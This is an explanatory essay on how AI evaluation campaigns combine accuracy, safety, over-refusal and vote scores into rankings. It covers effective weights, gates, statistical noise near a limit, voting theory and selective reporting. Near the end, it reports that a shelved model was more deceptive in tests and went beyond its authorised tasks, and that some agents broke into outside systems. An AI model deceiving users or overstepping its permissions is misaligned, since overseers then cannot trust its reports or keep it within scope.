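When a report puts an expert error rate next to a model's rating, readers can decide how much each one matters. A composite score replaces their judgement with a weight for each track. Organisers usually publish the weights, but a track weighted at 30% can have far more or less than 30% of the influence on the ranking.

### Nominal and effective weight

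The nominal weight is the multiplier in the formula. Suppose the composite *Y* is a weighted sum of the track scores:

$$Y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

If a model gains one point on track *i*, its composite rises by $w_i$. The effective weight is the share of the differences between the models' composites that the track accounts for:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i \, \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

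The variance, Var(*Y*), measures how much the composite differs between models. The covariance measures how much the track's score rises and falls with the composite. The tracks' shares add up to 1.

If two uncorrelated tracks each have a weight of one half, and their scores have standard deviations of 15 points and 3 points, the first contributes 0.25 × 225 = 56.25 to the variance of the composite and the second contributes 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The first track therefore accounts for 56.25/58.5, or 96%, of that variance. To give the tracks equal influence, the organisers would need nominal weights of 1/6 and 5/6.

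Correlation between the tracks also changes the shares. If the two tracks correlate at 0.5, the second track's share rises from 4% to 11%, because models that do well on it also tend to do well on the first. If they correlate at −0.5, its share falls to −7%, which means that models with better scores on the second track tend to have lower composites.

The invented models P, Q and R are an extreme case. With min–max scaling and equal weights, the effective weights are 72% for accuracy, 91% for votes and −63% for safety, measured as resistance to attack. Safety's effective weight is negative because it ranks the models in the opposite order to accuracy and votes, which together outweigh it. It stays negative until safety's nominal weight reaches about 48%. Three models are too few for the percentages to mean much, but an organiser who announced that safety counts for a third of this score would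 mislead readers.

Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli made the general point in 2013 about composite indicators, such as rankings of universities and countries. They used a related measure of influence, the share of the composite's variation that would disappear, on average, if one indicator were held fixed.

The nominal weight still shows a developer how much the composite will rise if one model improves. Readers need the effective weights to see which tracks separated the models in a particular campaign.

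### The weights at which P, Q and R win

Under equal weights and min–max scaling, Q beat P by 0.681 to 0.667. To see how much that result depends on the weights, let safety have weight *s* and let accuracy and votes share the rest equally. The composites are then:

- P: 1 − *s*
- Q: 0.6875(1 − *s*) + 0.667*s*
- R: *s*

P leads when *s* is below about 0.32, Q leads between 0.32 and 0.67, and R leads above that. With equal weights, *s* is 0.333, just inside Q's range. If the organisers had rounded the safety weight down to 30%, P would have won.

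Readers learn more from these ranges than from a ranking. They can see that Q is the best choice whether safety counts for 40% or half, so people who disagree only about those two weights have no reason to argue. They can also see that the organisers' choice of a third is close to the weight at which Q would lose first place, which a ranking wouldn't show.

The weight ranges depend on how the scores are scaled. Under min–max scaling, adding the weak model S moves the boundaries from 0.32 and 0.67 to 0.67 and 0.90. At a safety weight of 0.50, Q wins before S is added and P wins afterwards, so a weight means little unless the report also states the scale. With fixed endpoints and a reference model, the boundaries are 0.32 and 0.63, and adding S doesn't change them.

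The calculation also assumes that accuracy and votes have equal weights. Without that assumption, the possible weightings form a triangle. P leads in 52% of it, Q in 37% and R in 11%. R can't lead unless safety has a weight of at least 0.6.

With more than three tracks, organisers can't plot the regions on a page. They can instead sample thousands of weightings at random and count how often each model wins.

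### Ten thousand random weightings

*aiXamine* used this method in its August 2026 version, which covers 121 models. The suite has nine groups of tests, including hallucination, privacy, code security and over-refusal, and every score runs from 0 to 100, with higher being better. It has no general capability or human-judgement track, so its results only show how weights behave among safety, security and privacy tests.

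The researchers first wrote six sets of weights. One is equal, and the others represent the priorities of particular users. The healthcare set, for instance, emphasises hallucination, privacy and safety, and the code assistant set emphasises code security and resistance to attack. They then ranked the 15 best models under each set. These are the ranks of five of them (the suite's own tables shorten some names, so that GPT-5 mini appears as "GPT-5"):

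| Model | Equal weights | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Content moderator | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 15 |

Four of the 15 models rank first under at least one set of weights. On average, 27% of model pairs change order between two sets of weights. GPT-4o moves the most because it has the best privacy score (91.1) and the worst score for resisting jailbreaks (51.4). GPT-5 mini never falls below third, so a buyer who is unsure about the weights has a good reason to prefer it.

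The published scores also show that groups with equal weights can have unequal influence. Each of the nine groups has a nominal weight of 11%, but among the 15 leading models, the covariance formula gives hallucination an effective weight of 28%, fairness 17%, jailbreak resistance 15% and privacy roughly zero. Privacy scores vary widely, from 48.4 to 91.1, but the models that do well on privacy often do badly elsewhere. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, has the lowest privacy score and the highest score for resisting jailbreaks (99.5). Raising one model's privacy score by 9 points would still add a point to its total, but the privacy scores of these 15 models don't help to predict their order.

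To check that the instability didn't come from their choice of six sets, the researchers drew 10,000 weightings from the symmetric Dirichlet distribution that makes every combination of weights equally likely. One way to draw from it is to cut a stick at eight random points and use the lengths of the nine pieces as the weights. On average, the longest piece is 31% of the stick and the shortest is about 1%, so the method tests many weightings that are far from equal.

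Together, the four models that lead under equal weights took first place in 82% of the random draws of weights, and eight models came first at least once. On average, the top five under random weights included 67% of the equal-weights top five, or between three and four models. Across all the models, the equal-weights ranking had a mean Kendall's τ of 0.775 with the random-weights rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 11% of pairs changed order on average.

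The researchers conclude that the broad tiers are stable and that the order within the top tier depends on the weights. The evidence supports this, although the 11% and the 27% aren't directly comparable, because the 11% includes many pairs of very unequal models. For example, one distilled version of Llama 3.1 scores 50.9 overall against 81.8 for GPT-5 mini, and could overtake it only if nearly all the weight went to privacy and over-refusal. The stability of such pairs is little help to a buyer choosing among the best five models.

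The 82% is also not the probability that a given buyer should choose one of the top four. The draws treat every weighting as equally likely, but a real buyer, such as a hospital, sets weights according to its priorities.

### A contest that its weights decided

In some competitions, prizes depend on the weights. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a contest in which teams built AI agents to look after industrial equipment such as chillers. In the planning track, teams improved the prompts that set what the agents do and in what order. In the execution track, they improved how the agents carried out a fixed plan. All teams used the same Llama model. Of the 149 registered teams, 11 had scores in both tracks. Both tracks measure capability, but combining them poses the same problem as in a campaign with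 a safety track.

Within each track, the organisers gave 60% of the weight to the public test scenarios, 30% to hidden ones and 10% to a measure of meaning called *t-match*. For the final score, they weighted planning at 40% and execution at 60%, because they thought execution was harder and closer to real use. The last column below shows the results with equal track weights.

| Team | Planning | Execution | Official final score | With equal track weights |
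|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Maintenance Crew | 56.528 | 57.318 | 57.002 | 56.923 |
| WaterLevel | 60.049 | 54.593 | 56.775 | 57.321 |
| LostSouls | 51.857 | 51.869 | 51.864 | 51.863 |
| BlueCube | 60.049 | 46.406 | 51.863 | 53.228 |

Smart Maintenance Crew beats WaterLevel only if execution has a weight above about 56%. LostSouls beat BlueCube to third place by 0.001 points, and lowering the execution weight by less than 0.01 percentage points would have tied them.

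The 60% weight for execution also didn't have the effect the organisers intended, because planning had more influence on the ranking. The 11 teams differed more in planning (standard deviation 9.6 points) than in execution (5.7 points). By the covariance formula, planning accounts for 56% of the differences in the final score and execution for 44%.

A mistake caused an even larger gap between nominal and effective weight. The scenario scores ran from 0 to 100, but *t-match* ran from 0 to 1, and nobody converted it before adding it. Despite its 10% weight, it therefore added at most 0.05 points to a track score. Removing it would have changed the winner's lead from 0.227 to 0.230. Converting it to the 0–100 scale would have put WaterLevel first and BlueCube third.

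Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of the execution weight and the scale of *t-match*, and the official winner came first in 44% of them. That percentage depends on which combinations they tried, and some ignored one track completely because the execution weights ranged from 0 to 1. It is more telling that either of two modest changes, weighting the tracks equally or correcting the scale, was enough to change the winner.

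The result was also too close for any choice of weights to identify a clear winner. Each track had only 11 hidden scenarios, so one more success in the hidden execution test would have raised a team's final score by 0.6 × 0.3 × 9.09, or about 1.6 points, which is seven times the winning margin. The organisers could fairly have declared a tie for first place.

### Who or what can set the weights

The 2008 handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes several methods for choosing weights, and treats the weights as value judgements whichever method the organisers use. This is easy to forget when a computer calculates the weights by a statistical method. Principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used to build their capability score, is a sensible choice when several tests are meant to measure one quality, because it gives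 the most weight to the tests that agree. However, it doesn't measure how important each test is. For P, Q and R, the first component gives resistance to attack the opposite sign from accuracy and votes, so a model would lose points for being safer.

Another statistical method sets the weights so that every track has the same effective weight. This fixes the problem of the 15-point and 3-point tracks but, like min–max scaling, it exaggerates small differences on a test that nearly every model passes.

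A panel of experts can judge directly how important each criterion is, and its members can give reasons that others can challenge. The Analytic Hierarchy Process is a common way to turn their judgements into weights. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts compare the criteria two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. The comparisons go into a table, and the weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that best fits all the comparisons together.

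Suppose a panel says that safety is 3 times as important as capability, capability is twice as important as preference, and safety is 6 times as important as preference. These answers are fully consistent, since 3 × 2 = 6, and they give weights of 67% for safety, 22% for capability and 11% for preference. With these weights and min–max scaling, R narrowly beats Q. If the panel had instead said that safety is 3 times as important as preference, the weights would be 59%, 25% and 16%, and Q would win.

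The second set of answers is slightly inconsistent. The method measures this with the consistency ratio, which is the inconsistency in the table divided by the average inconsistency of tables filled in at random. The ratio here is about 0.05, well within the limit of 0.15 that He and colleagues use. If the panel had said that preference was 3 times as important as safety, the ratio would be about 0.86 and the panel would have to answer again. The check identifies answers that are too inconsistent, but it gives no basis for choosing between the two acceptable sets, which produce different winners.

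He and colleagues had language models make the comparisons and used the weights to judge which of two answers was better. With a weaker judge model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy rose from 69.83% with direct scoring to 75.35% with a version of the method that allows for uncertainty. The strongest judge model did no better with it. The gain in accuracy doesn't show that a language model could replace the panel, because each pair of answers in those tests had a known correct choice, and there is none for how much safety should count.

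The main problem with using a panel to set weights is that the question "How much more important is safety than capability?" has no clear meaning. An expert may be thinking of the difference between a safe model and a disastrous one, while the models in the campaign let through between 2% and 20% of attacks. It is better to ask whether cutting attack success from 20% to 2% is worth more or less than raising accuracy from 70% to 90%. The answer still depends on who is on the panel, so the report should name its members.

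Letting users choose their own weights avoids the need for a panel, and aiXamine's weights are adjustable for this reason. A hospital and a software firm have no reason to agree on weights, and each knows its own work better than the organisers do. But users see only the nominal weights, so a hospital that doubles the weight on privacy may not realise how little influence privacy had to begin with. Sellers can also choose the weights that favour them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each truthfully advertise a first place in at least one of aiXamine's six rankings.

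The remaining method is to estimate what each failure costs and set the weights from those estimates. The office pays $2 to fix each mistake, and each month it gives its assistant 10,000 tasks and faces 50 attacks. If a successful attack costs it $500, then across the range from P to R, accuracy is worth $4,000 a month and resistance to attack $4,500. On a min–max scale, and leaving votes aside, the right weights are therefore 47% for accuracy and 53% for safety, and Q wins. When S joins, the attack range grows from 18 points to 78 and is worth $19,500. The right weight for safety rises to 83%, but Q still wins because the office's costs haven't changed.

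Of these methods, this one best justifies a particular weight, and it adjusts to the scale automatically. Its weakness is that the $500 has to be estimated. A firm may have records of past break-ins from which to estimate such a figure, but for rare and severe harms the estimate may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which would make the weights wrong too.

### Whether equal weights are neutral

Faced with these difficulties, many organisers weight every track equally. Equal weights need no data, anyone can check them, and organisers can't adjust them to help a favourite. Many people also see them as neutral, reasoning that treating every track alike avoids taking a position on what matters.

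Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the organisers divide the tests. With three tracks, safety gets a third of the weight. If the organisers split safety into five results and weight all seven results equally, safety gets 71%. If those five results all resembled attack success, R would then win instead of Q.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) makes a deeper objection, that any aggregate score sets how much each kind of error counts and assumes a share of unsafe requests. Suppose a cautious model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 88% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 88% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones. If a test counts every prompt equally and 80% of its prompts are harmless, the permissive model scores 96% and the cautious one 90%. If 80% are harmful, the scores are reversed. Even pooling XSTest's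 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts would slightly favour the permissive model.

Averaging the two rates gives both models 93% whatever the mix of prompts, but it still assumes how bad a harmful answer is relative to a needless refusal. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 real requests is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, the cautious model gives 2 harmful answers and needlessly refuses 11,988 requests, while the permissive model gives 12 harmful answers and needlessly refuses 1,998. Calling this a tie treats the 10 extra harmful answers as exactly as bad as the 9,990 extra needless refusals, or 999 refusals for each harmful answer. If 1 in 100 requests were harmful, the same equal weights would treat one harmful answer as being as bad as 99 needless refusals.

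Either trade-off may be reasonable. For a request about bomb-making, 999 needless refusals might be far too few to accept, but the same number might be far too many for a request for a rude poem. The organisers have chosen a trade-off in both cases, and describing the weights as equal hides that choice.

One can fairly defend equal weights as a default, especially where the ranges show that the same model wins under most weightings, on the grounds that every alternative also implies a trade-off and a simple convention is better than a disputed one, but this doesn't make them neutral. Reynolds allows that a decision-maker can propose how much each kind of error matters and what share of requests is unsafe for a particular use, but regards the resulting score as a new claim that needs its own evidence. Organisers who keep equal weights can at least publish the trade-off those weights imply,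 such as 999 refusals per harmful answer, together with the share of harmful requests they assumed.

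## Trading off, setting minimums, or keeping the scores apart

Different weights would change the rate of 999 needless refusals per harmful answer, but every weighted score has some rate. Using one therefore means accepting that enough good results on one track can make up for any bad result on another, which some people reject for some harms. When organisers choose how to combine the scores, they are also deciding how far one track may compensate for another.

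### What each rule allows

The scores here run from 0 to 1, and higher is always better. A weighted mean allows full compensation between them. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in accuracy offsets a loss of 0.1 in safety, however unsafe the model already is.

The geometric mean multiplies the *k* scores together and takes the *k*-th root. The lower a score is, the larger the gain needed on other tracks to offset a further drop, and a zero on one track makes the whole result zero. The distance to the ideal point measures how far a model is from a perfect score on every track, so the largest shortfall counts most. The worst-score rule uses only a model's lowest score. ARIA applies the same rule to risk by using only the highest score, because higher is worse.

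A gate is a minimum that a system must reach on one track, whatever it scores on the others. It only removes systems, so the organisers need another rule to rank those that pass. Under a strict priority order, the organisers compare systems on the most important track first and use the next track only to break a tie.

The last option is to rank the systems only partially. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every track and better on at least one. Organisers can publish the set of undominated systems without choosing any weights.

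Here are the results for P, Q and R, measured by accuracy, share of attacks resisted, and expected share of votes won against a reference model rated 1400.

| Rule | P (0.90, 0.80, 0.586) | Q (0.80, 0.92, 0.571) | R (0.70, 0.98, 0.471) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.717 | Q |
| Geometric mean | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.686 | P |
| Distance to the ideal point | 0.728 | 0.723 | 0.649 | P |
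| Worst score | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.471 | P |
| Gate at 10% attack success, then the mean | excluded | 0.764 | 0.717 | Q |
| Strict priority, safety first | third | second | first | R |
| Undominated set | in | in | in | none |

P, the model most open to attack, wins under three rules meant to discourage lopsided results because every model's lowest score is its share of votes, so these rules give votes the most weight. Under the worst-score rule, safety has no effect. Against a weaker reference model rated 1200, all three models would win more votes, and P and Q would tie at 0.80. A worst-score rule therefore needs a common scale just as much as an average does.

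The problem with strict priority is that the second track hardly ever matters, because exact ties are rare. A model that lets through 2.0% of attacks ranks above a far more capable one that lets through 2.1%. Treating small differences as ties avoids this but can make the ranking circular. Suppose differences of up to 3 points count as ties, and three models have attack success rates of 2%, 4% and 6% and accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. The second model ties with the first on safety and beats it on accuracy, and the third beats the second in the same way. But the first beats the third on safety, because their attack success rates differ by 4 points.

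Keeping only the undominated models removes just the weak model S, because R equals it on two tracks and beats it on the third. The undominated set grows quickly with the number of tracks. If ten models have unrelated scores, on average about five are undominated with three tracks and more than nine with seven separate results.

### Libra-Leaderboard's three formulas

Li and colleagues compared three ways to combine a capability score *x* and a safety score *y* for Libra-Leaderboard, their joint ranking of language models:

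$$\text{average} = \frac{x+y}{2}, \qquad \text{root mean square} = \sqrt{\frac{x^2+y^2}{2}}$$

$$\text{distance rule} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2+(1-y)^2}{2}}$$

Suppose one model scores 0.9 on capability and 0.5 on safety, and another scores 0.7 on both. The even model gets 0.70 under all three rules. The uneven model gets 0.70 under the average, 0.64 under the distance rule, and 0.73 under the root mean square, because squaring gives high scores more weight. Li and colleagues chose the distance rule because it encourages balance.

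How strongly it does so depends on the model's current scores. A small gain in safety counts (1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*) times as much as an equal gain in capability. For the model with a capability of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.5, this ratio is 0.5/0.1, so safety counts five times as much. For a model with a capability of 0.3 and a safety score of 0.7, capability counts 2.3 times as much as safety. The first 26 models on the leaderboard varied far more in capability (roughly 20 to 90 out of 100) than in safety (roughly 55 to 85), so the formula gave developers of the least capable models a stronger reason to work on capability than on safety.

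In MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025), a news item from the Abu Dhabi university where the project began, Haonan Li says that the overall score penalises discrepancies between capability and safety, but this is true only in a limited sense. If the even model's capability rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and its safety stays the same, its overall score rises from 0.70 to 0.78 although the gap has widened. The rule also allows compensation at the extreme, since a model with perfect capability and zero safety scores 0.29, whereas a geometric mean would give it zero.

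Libra-Leaderboard also has a Safety Arena, where visitors can disguise a prompt with one of twelve ready-made attacks and then say which of two anonymous models was more helpful and which was safer. These votes did not count towards the first ranking, because the arena had just opened and had too little data. In the February 2025 news item, Li says that the arena's scoring "is reflected in the leaderboard", but the paper's April 2025 version still has the footnote excluding the votes from the first release. Both statements could be true if the votes were added after that release, but they don't establish that the current ranking includes them.

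### A composite as a reason to improve safety

Developers pay attention to leaderboards. If the headline score measures only capability, a developer that spends six months solely on safety may drop in the ranking. A composite score rewards that work by counting safety alongside capability. A gate set at a 10% safety failure rate gives a developer at 9% no reason to reach 2%, and a developer at 40% may decide that the gate is out of reach. Under a composite, both gain from every improvement.

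With a composite score, developers can move up the ranking by improving whichever scores are easiest to raise, and those may not be the safety scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines how many tests a developer would have to train for specially to take first place on a simple average. Suppose a model trails the leader by 2 points on the average of ten tests. It needs 20 more points in total to draw level, and these can come from any of the tests, say 12 from one and 8 from another. If mathematics scores are easier to raise than resistance to attack, the developer will work on mathematics.

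Organisers can answer part of this with a rule like Libra's, under which improving a neglected track raises the overall score most. They can also make special training harder, as Li and colleagues planned to do by drawing a new sample of safety datasets every quarter and publishing the old questions only afterwards. Neither measure guarantees that safety improves, but there is still a good case for a composite score as an incentive, because it can be better than a ranking that gives no credit for safety. Using the composite to decide whether a system is safe enough to release is much harder to defend.

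### Gates and harms without a price

A firm can reasonably trade accuracy in its own work against its own security, because it bears the consequences of both. But many harms fall on people who get nothing in return, which is the case for requiring a minimum safety score. Better bookkeeping at a firm, however accurate, does not compensate someone in another country who dies of an engineered disease. Building codes similarly require a fire exit regardless of a building's other qualities.

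Critics can point out that a gate also involves a trade-off. A limit of 10% accepts nearly one successful attack in ten, so whoever set it has already given up some safety for something else. The implied trade-off is also strange, because a model at 10.1% fails even if it solves every task, while a model at 9.9% that solves half of them passes. Once a model is under the limit, the gate gives it no credit for being safer still.

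But a gate can be useful without expressing what safety is worth at every level. It helps when nobody can estimate how much weight a harm should get and the person making the decision would be tempted to give it too little. The organisers set the acceptable risk in advance and don't revisit it when an impressive model arrives. This works only if the gate covers that harm specifically. A general attack success rate counts a rude poem and help with a pathogen as one success each, so the gate would need a separate limit on successful attacks involving serious biological requests.

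### Noise near the limit

Suppose the limit is 10% and a model lets through 16 of 200 attacks, or 8%. It passes, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 5% to about 13%.

Even a model with a true rate of 8% would let through more than 20 attacks, and so fail, in about 12% of such tests. With five such gates and independent errors, it would fail at least one almost half the time. A model with a true rate of 12%, which should fail, would pass about 23% of the time, or about 54% if its developer could take the test three times and keep the best result.

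The organisers can instead require good evidence that the true rate is below 10%. At the usual 95% standard, a model may let through at most 12 of the 200 attacks. This protects the public better, but a model with a true rate of 8%, which should pass, would pass only about 18% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the organisers would need about 1,300 attacks.

Organisers can reduce this drawback by allowing a third verdict besides pass and fail. With 200 attacks, a model passes if 12 or fewer succeed and fails if 28 or more do. Anything in between leads to a larger test, whose size the organisers fix beforehand. Where a mistake would be tolerable, they can compare the measured rate directly with the limit. Where the attacks seek help with a pathogen, the developer should have to show that the true rate is below the limit.

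### Where the limit comes from

Running more attacks gives a more precise rate but doesn't show that 10% is the right limit. Reynolds similarly argues that a stable result doesn't by itself justify the threshold behind a pass/fail label.

An organisation that knows how it will use the system can calculate a limit on the attack success rate. The office in the earlier example faces 50 attacks a month. If it can tolerate an average of one success a month, the limit is 1/50, or 2%, and only R meets it. At a 10% success rate, it would expect five. The organisers of a general campaign don't know how many attacks a reader will face, so any single limit they set will be partly arbitrary. They can still publish the assumption behind the limit so that critics have something specific to dispute.

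A limit also creates pressure to move it, especially when the people who apply it bear the consequences of a failure. Two decisions by AI developers in 2026 show this pressure in different ways.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what work it had done.

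The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Jain on a decrease in "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. OpenAI did not let this gain offset the failures, as a weighted mean might have. The two changes may be connected, since a model that gives up less easily may also be less willing to stop when it lacks permission. If so, a composite score would have rewarded the same tendency as persistence and penalised it as overreach.

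So OpenAI treated conduct as a gate, or at least came close. But Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and neither Rai nor NDTV Profit gives a score or numerical limit. Without a limit published in advance, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a gate or judged that this model's faults outweighed its merits.

The decision does show that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of a safety result. It came just before OpenAI's developer conference, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched a competing model the same day. But OpenAI was also under pressure to hold the model back. Its agents had recently broken into outside systems, a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop new releases. OpenAI could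 also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it planned to train the shelved model further. A developer with nothing else to sell and no outside scrutiny would find it harder to hold back a model.

### Anthropic makes a pause conditional

Anthropic's policy used to contain an explicit gate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original version acknowledged that this could mean pausing the training of more powerful models until the safeguards were adequate.

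Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same model with the same inadequate safeguards could therefore lead to a pause in one year but not in another, depending on a competitor's progress. In this section's terms, keeping up with competitors can now compensate for missing safeguards.

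*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives two reasons for the change. The first is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every leading developer, so if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The second is that the old gate gave Anthropic a motive not to notice that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

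In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, adds that the commitment was never absolute. He says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

The collective action argument is serious because a pause by one company doesn't stop the others. But if two equally advanced developers each promise to pause only when they have a significant lead, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are. A promise to pause if the other does too would avoid this, and Rai reports that the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace of development in September. Until companies make such an agreement, the lead condition means the gate won't apply when competition is closest, which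 is also when a developer is most likely to take shortcuts.

The argument about motives is stronger, but it supports a different remedy. If a developer has a reason not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold, someone else can decide whether it has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes external review of risk reports, which should help if the reviewers are independent.

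Neither argument gives the organisers of an outside campaign a reason to drop their gates. They don't lose a race when a model fails, and failing a model doesn't stop anyone from building the next one. A failure only means the campaign won't recommend that model.

### Separate scores and the reader's choice

Separate scores let users decide for themselves how much accuracy to trade for safety. They also preserve information about why an output failed. Reynolds notes that the same failure record can come from incapacity, a safety refusal, conflicting instructions or a broken tool. In his small pilot of 54 model outputs, 46 complied with the policy under test but only 36 fully succeeded at the task, so at least ten complied without fully succeeding. A single label of either pass or fail would misdescribe those outputs.

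But many readers have neither the time nor the knowledge to weigh a dozen results. If the organisers don't produce a ranking, a newspaper or a developer's marketing department will, probably with less care. A fairly good solution is for the organisers to publish the separate scores together with rankings for a few named uses, and to show the weights at which first place changes.

A harder problem is that whoever chooses a system may not be the one it harms. A firm that picks P for its accuracy may not mind that P is easy to misuse against other people. Presenting the scores differently doesn't fix this, because the firm could understand them perfectly and still choose P.

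The most defensible arrangement is therefore to use gates for severe harm to people who have no say in the choice, report separate scores for the rest, and calculate a composite only for a stated use. If the 10% limit on attack success guarded against such a harm, the campaign would exclude P, and readers would choose between Q and R by their own priorities. The organisers would still have to defend the limit, but they wouldn't have to claim that everyone gives accuracy the same weight.

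### Treating each benchmark as a voter

Someone who distrusts exchange rates between scores may keep only the order of the models on each test. The campaign then has to combine these rankings into one result, as an election combines ballots. Arrow's theorem implies that, with three or more models, any rule for doing this will have faults on some sets of rankings. Under the mean win rate, for example, adding a new model can reverse the order of two old ones.

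Zhang and Hardt tested how much this can change real rankings. They took the top fifth of the models in each of eleven benchmark collections that use win rates, and searched for weaker models whose addition would change the order most. In more than half of the collections, at least one top model could move half the length of the table or more.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt looked for a different weakness in seven test collections that use them. They calculated the effect of replacing part of a test's answer key with random answers, which pushes the models' scores on that test closer together without changing their order. The more the tests' results disagreed within a collection, the more such changes could alter the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.96. In the OpenLLM collection of 100 models, at least one model could move about 45 places even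 if every test kept at least half of its real answers.

That result is less worrying than it sounds. Compressing the scores on one test changes the ranking in the same way as giving that test less weight, so Zhang and Hardt were in effect searching for the most disruptive weights. A campaign that fixes its weights and answer keys won't suffer these changes by accident. But a joint campaign's ranking will still depend heavily on the weights it chooses, because its tracks are likely to disagree.

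Gordienko and colleagues offer a partial answer, because real benchmarks produce only some of the possible sets of ballots. Besides the single order of models described earlier, they identify two patterns that keep pairwise majorities consistent. One is near-agreement, where any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models. The other is separation into groups, where every criterion places one group of models entirely above or entirely below the rest, and the models within each group can be split again in the same way.

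On the HELM data, pairwise majorities among three measures of accuracy were always consistent, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, they were consistent in about 81% of cases. The second result is more relevant to a joint campaign, which also mixes different kinds of measures, though none of these criteria measured safety.

When the majority comparisons form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for one model that still beats every other. If there is none, the organisers can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist that excluded at least one model.

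Majority rule can give safety too little weight even when it ranks the systems consistently. P beats both Q and R on two of the three tracks, and it would still do so if it let through 90% of attacks, because a system that wins on accuracy and popularity wins overall whatever its safety score. Popularity also partly reflects capability, so those two tracks overlap. Anyone who thinks some failures are disqualifying needs to exclude systems with those failures before comparing the rest.

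Organisers can avoid Arrow's impossibility result if they keep the scores, which show the sizes of the differences between models as well as their order. The mean with fixed endpoints uses those sizes, which Arrow's theorem excludes, and meets his other conditions: it ranks models consistently, it respects unanimity, a new model doesn't affect the comparison of two old ones, and no single track dictates the result. However, it also assumes that differences on separate tracks are comparable. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if each voter's scores have their own arbitrary zero and unit. Organisers who average accuracy, attack success and votes therefore have to say how much a point on one track is worth on another.

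The geometric mean requires slightly less. If every track has a true zero, changing the unit on one track multiplies every model's result by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. But the organisers still have to choose what to count from zero. P's 0.80 looks close to R's 0.98 if they count attacks resisted, but P's result is ten times as bad as R's if they count attacks let through.

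## Selective reporting and what a joint report should contain

Selective reporting means publishing only some results, chosen because of what they show. P's developer could publish correct figures for P's accuracy and rating, both the best of the three models, and leave out the 20% of attacks that succeeded. Readers couldn't work out the missing result from those figures. P also looks safer when organisers count the attacks it resisted instead of those that succeeded, but readers can then work out one figure from the other.

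Selective reporting takes five main forms:

| What the organiser or developer selects | Example | What a reader needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The best of many variants | P's developer gets ratings for ten versions and publishes the highest | The number of versions |
| Benchmarks | A developer runs ten coding tests and prints the three that its model wins | A list of every test run |
| Rivals | R's developer compares R's accuracy with last year's models and leaves out P and Q | Scores for all the current rivals |
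| Settings | A new model's score with a generous harness stands next to an old model's score with a plain one | The configuration behind each number |
| Tracks | P's developer publishes accuracy and votes but no attack results | The plan for the whole campaign |

Every summary leaves out some results, and most summaries are harmless. The selection is a problem if the organisers would have chosen different results had the scores come out the other way. A front page that features whichever track went well has this problem, and one that always gives the main score from each track avoids it. Outsiders can rarely know what the organisers would have done, so a reporting plan dated before the results is much better evidence than a promise from the organisers.

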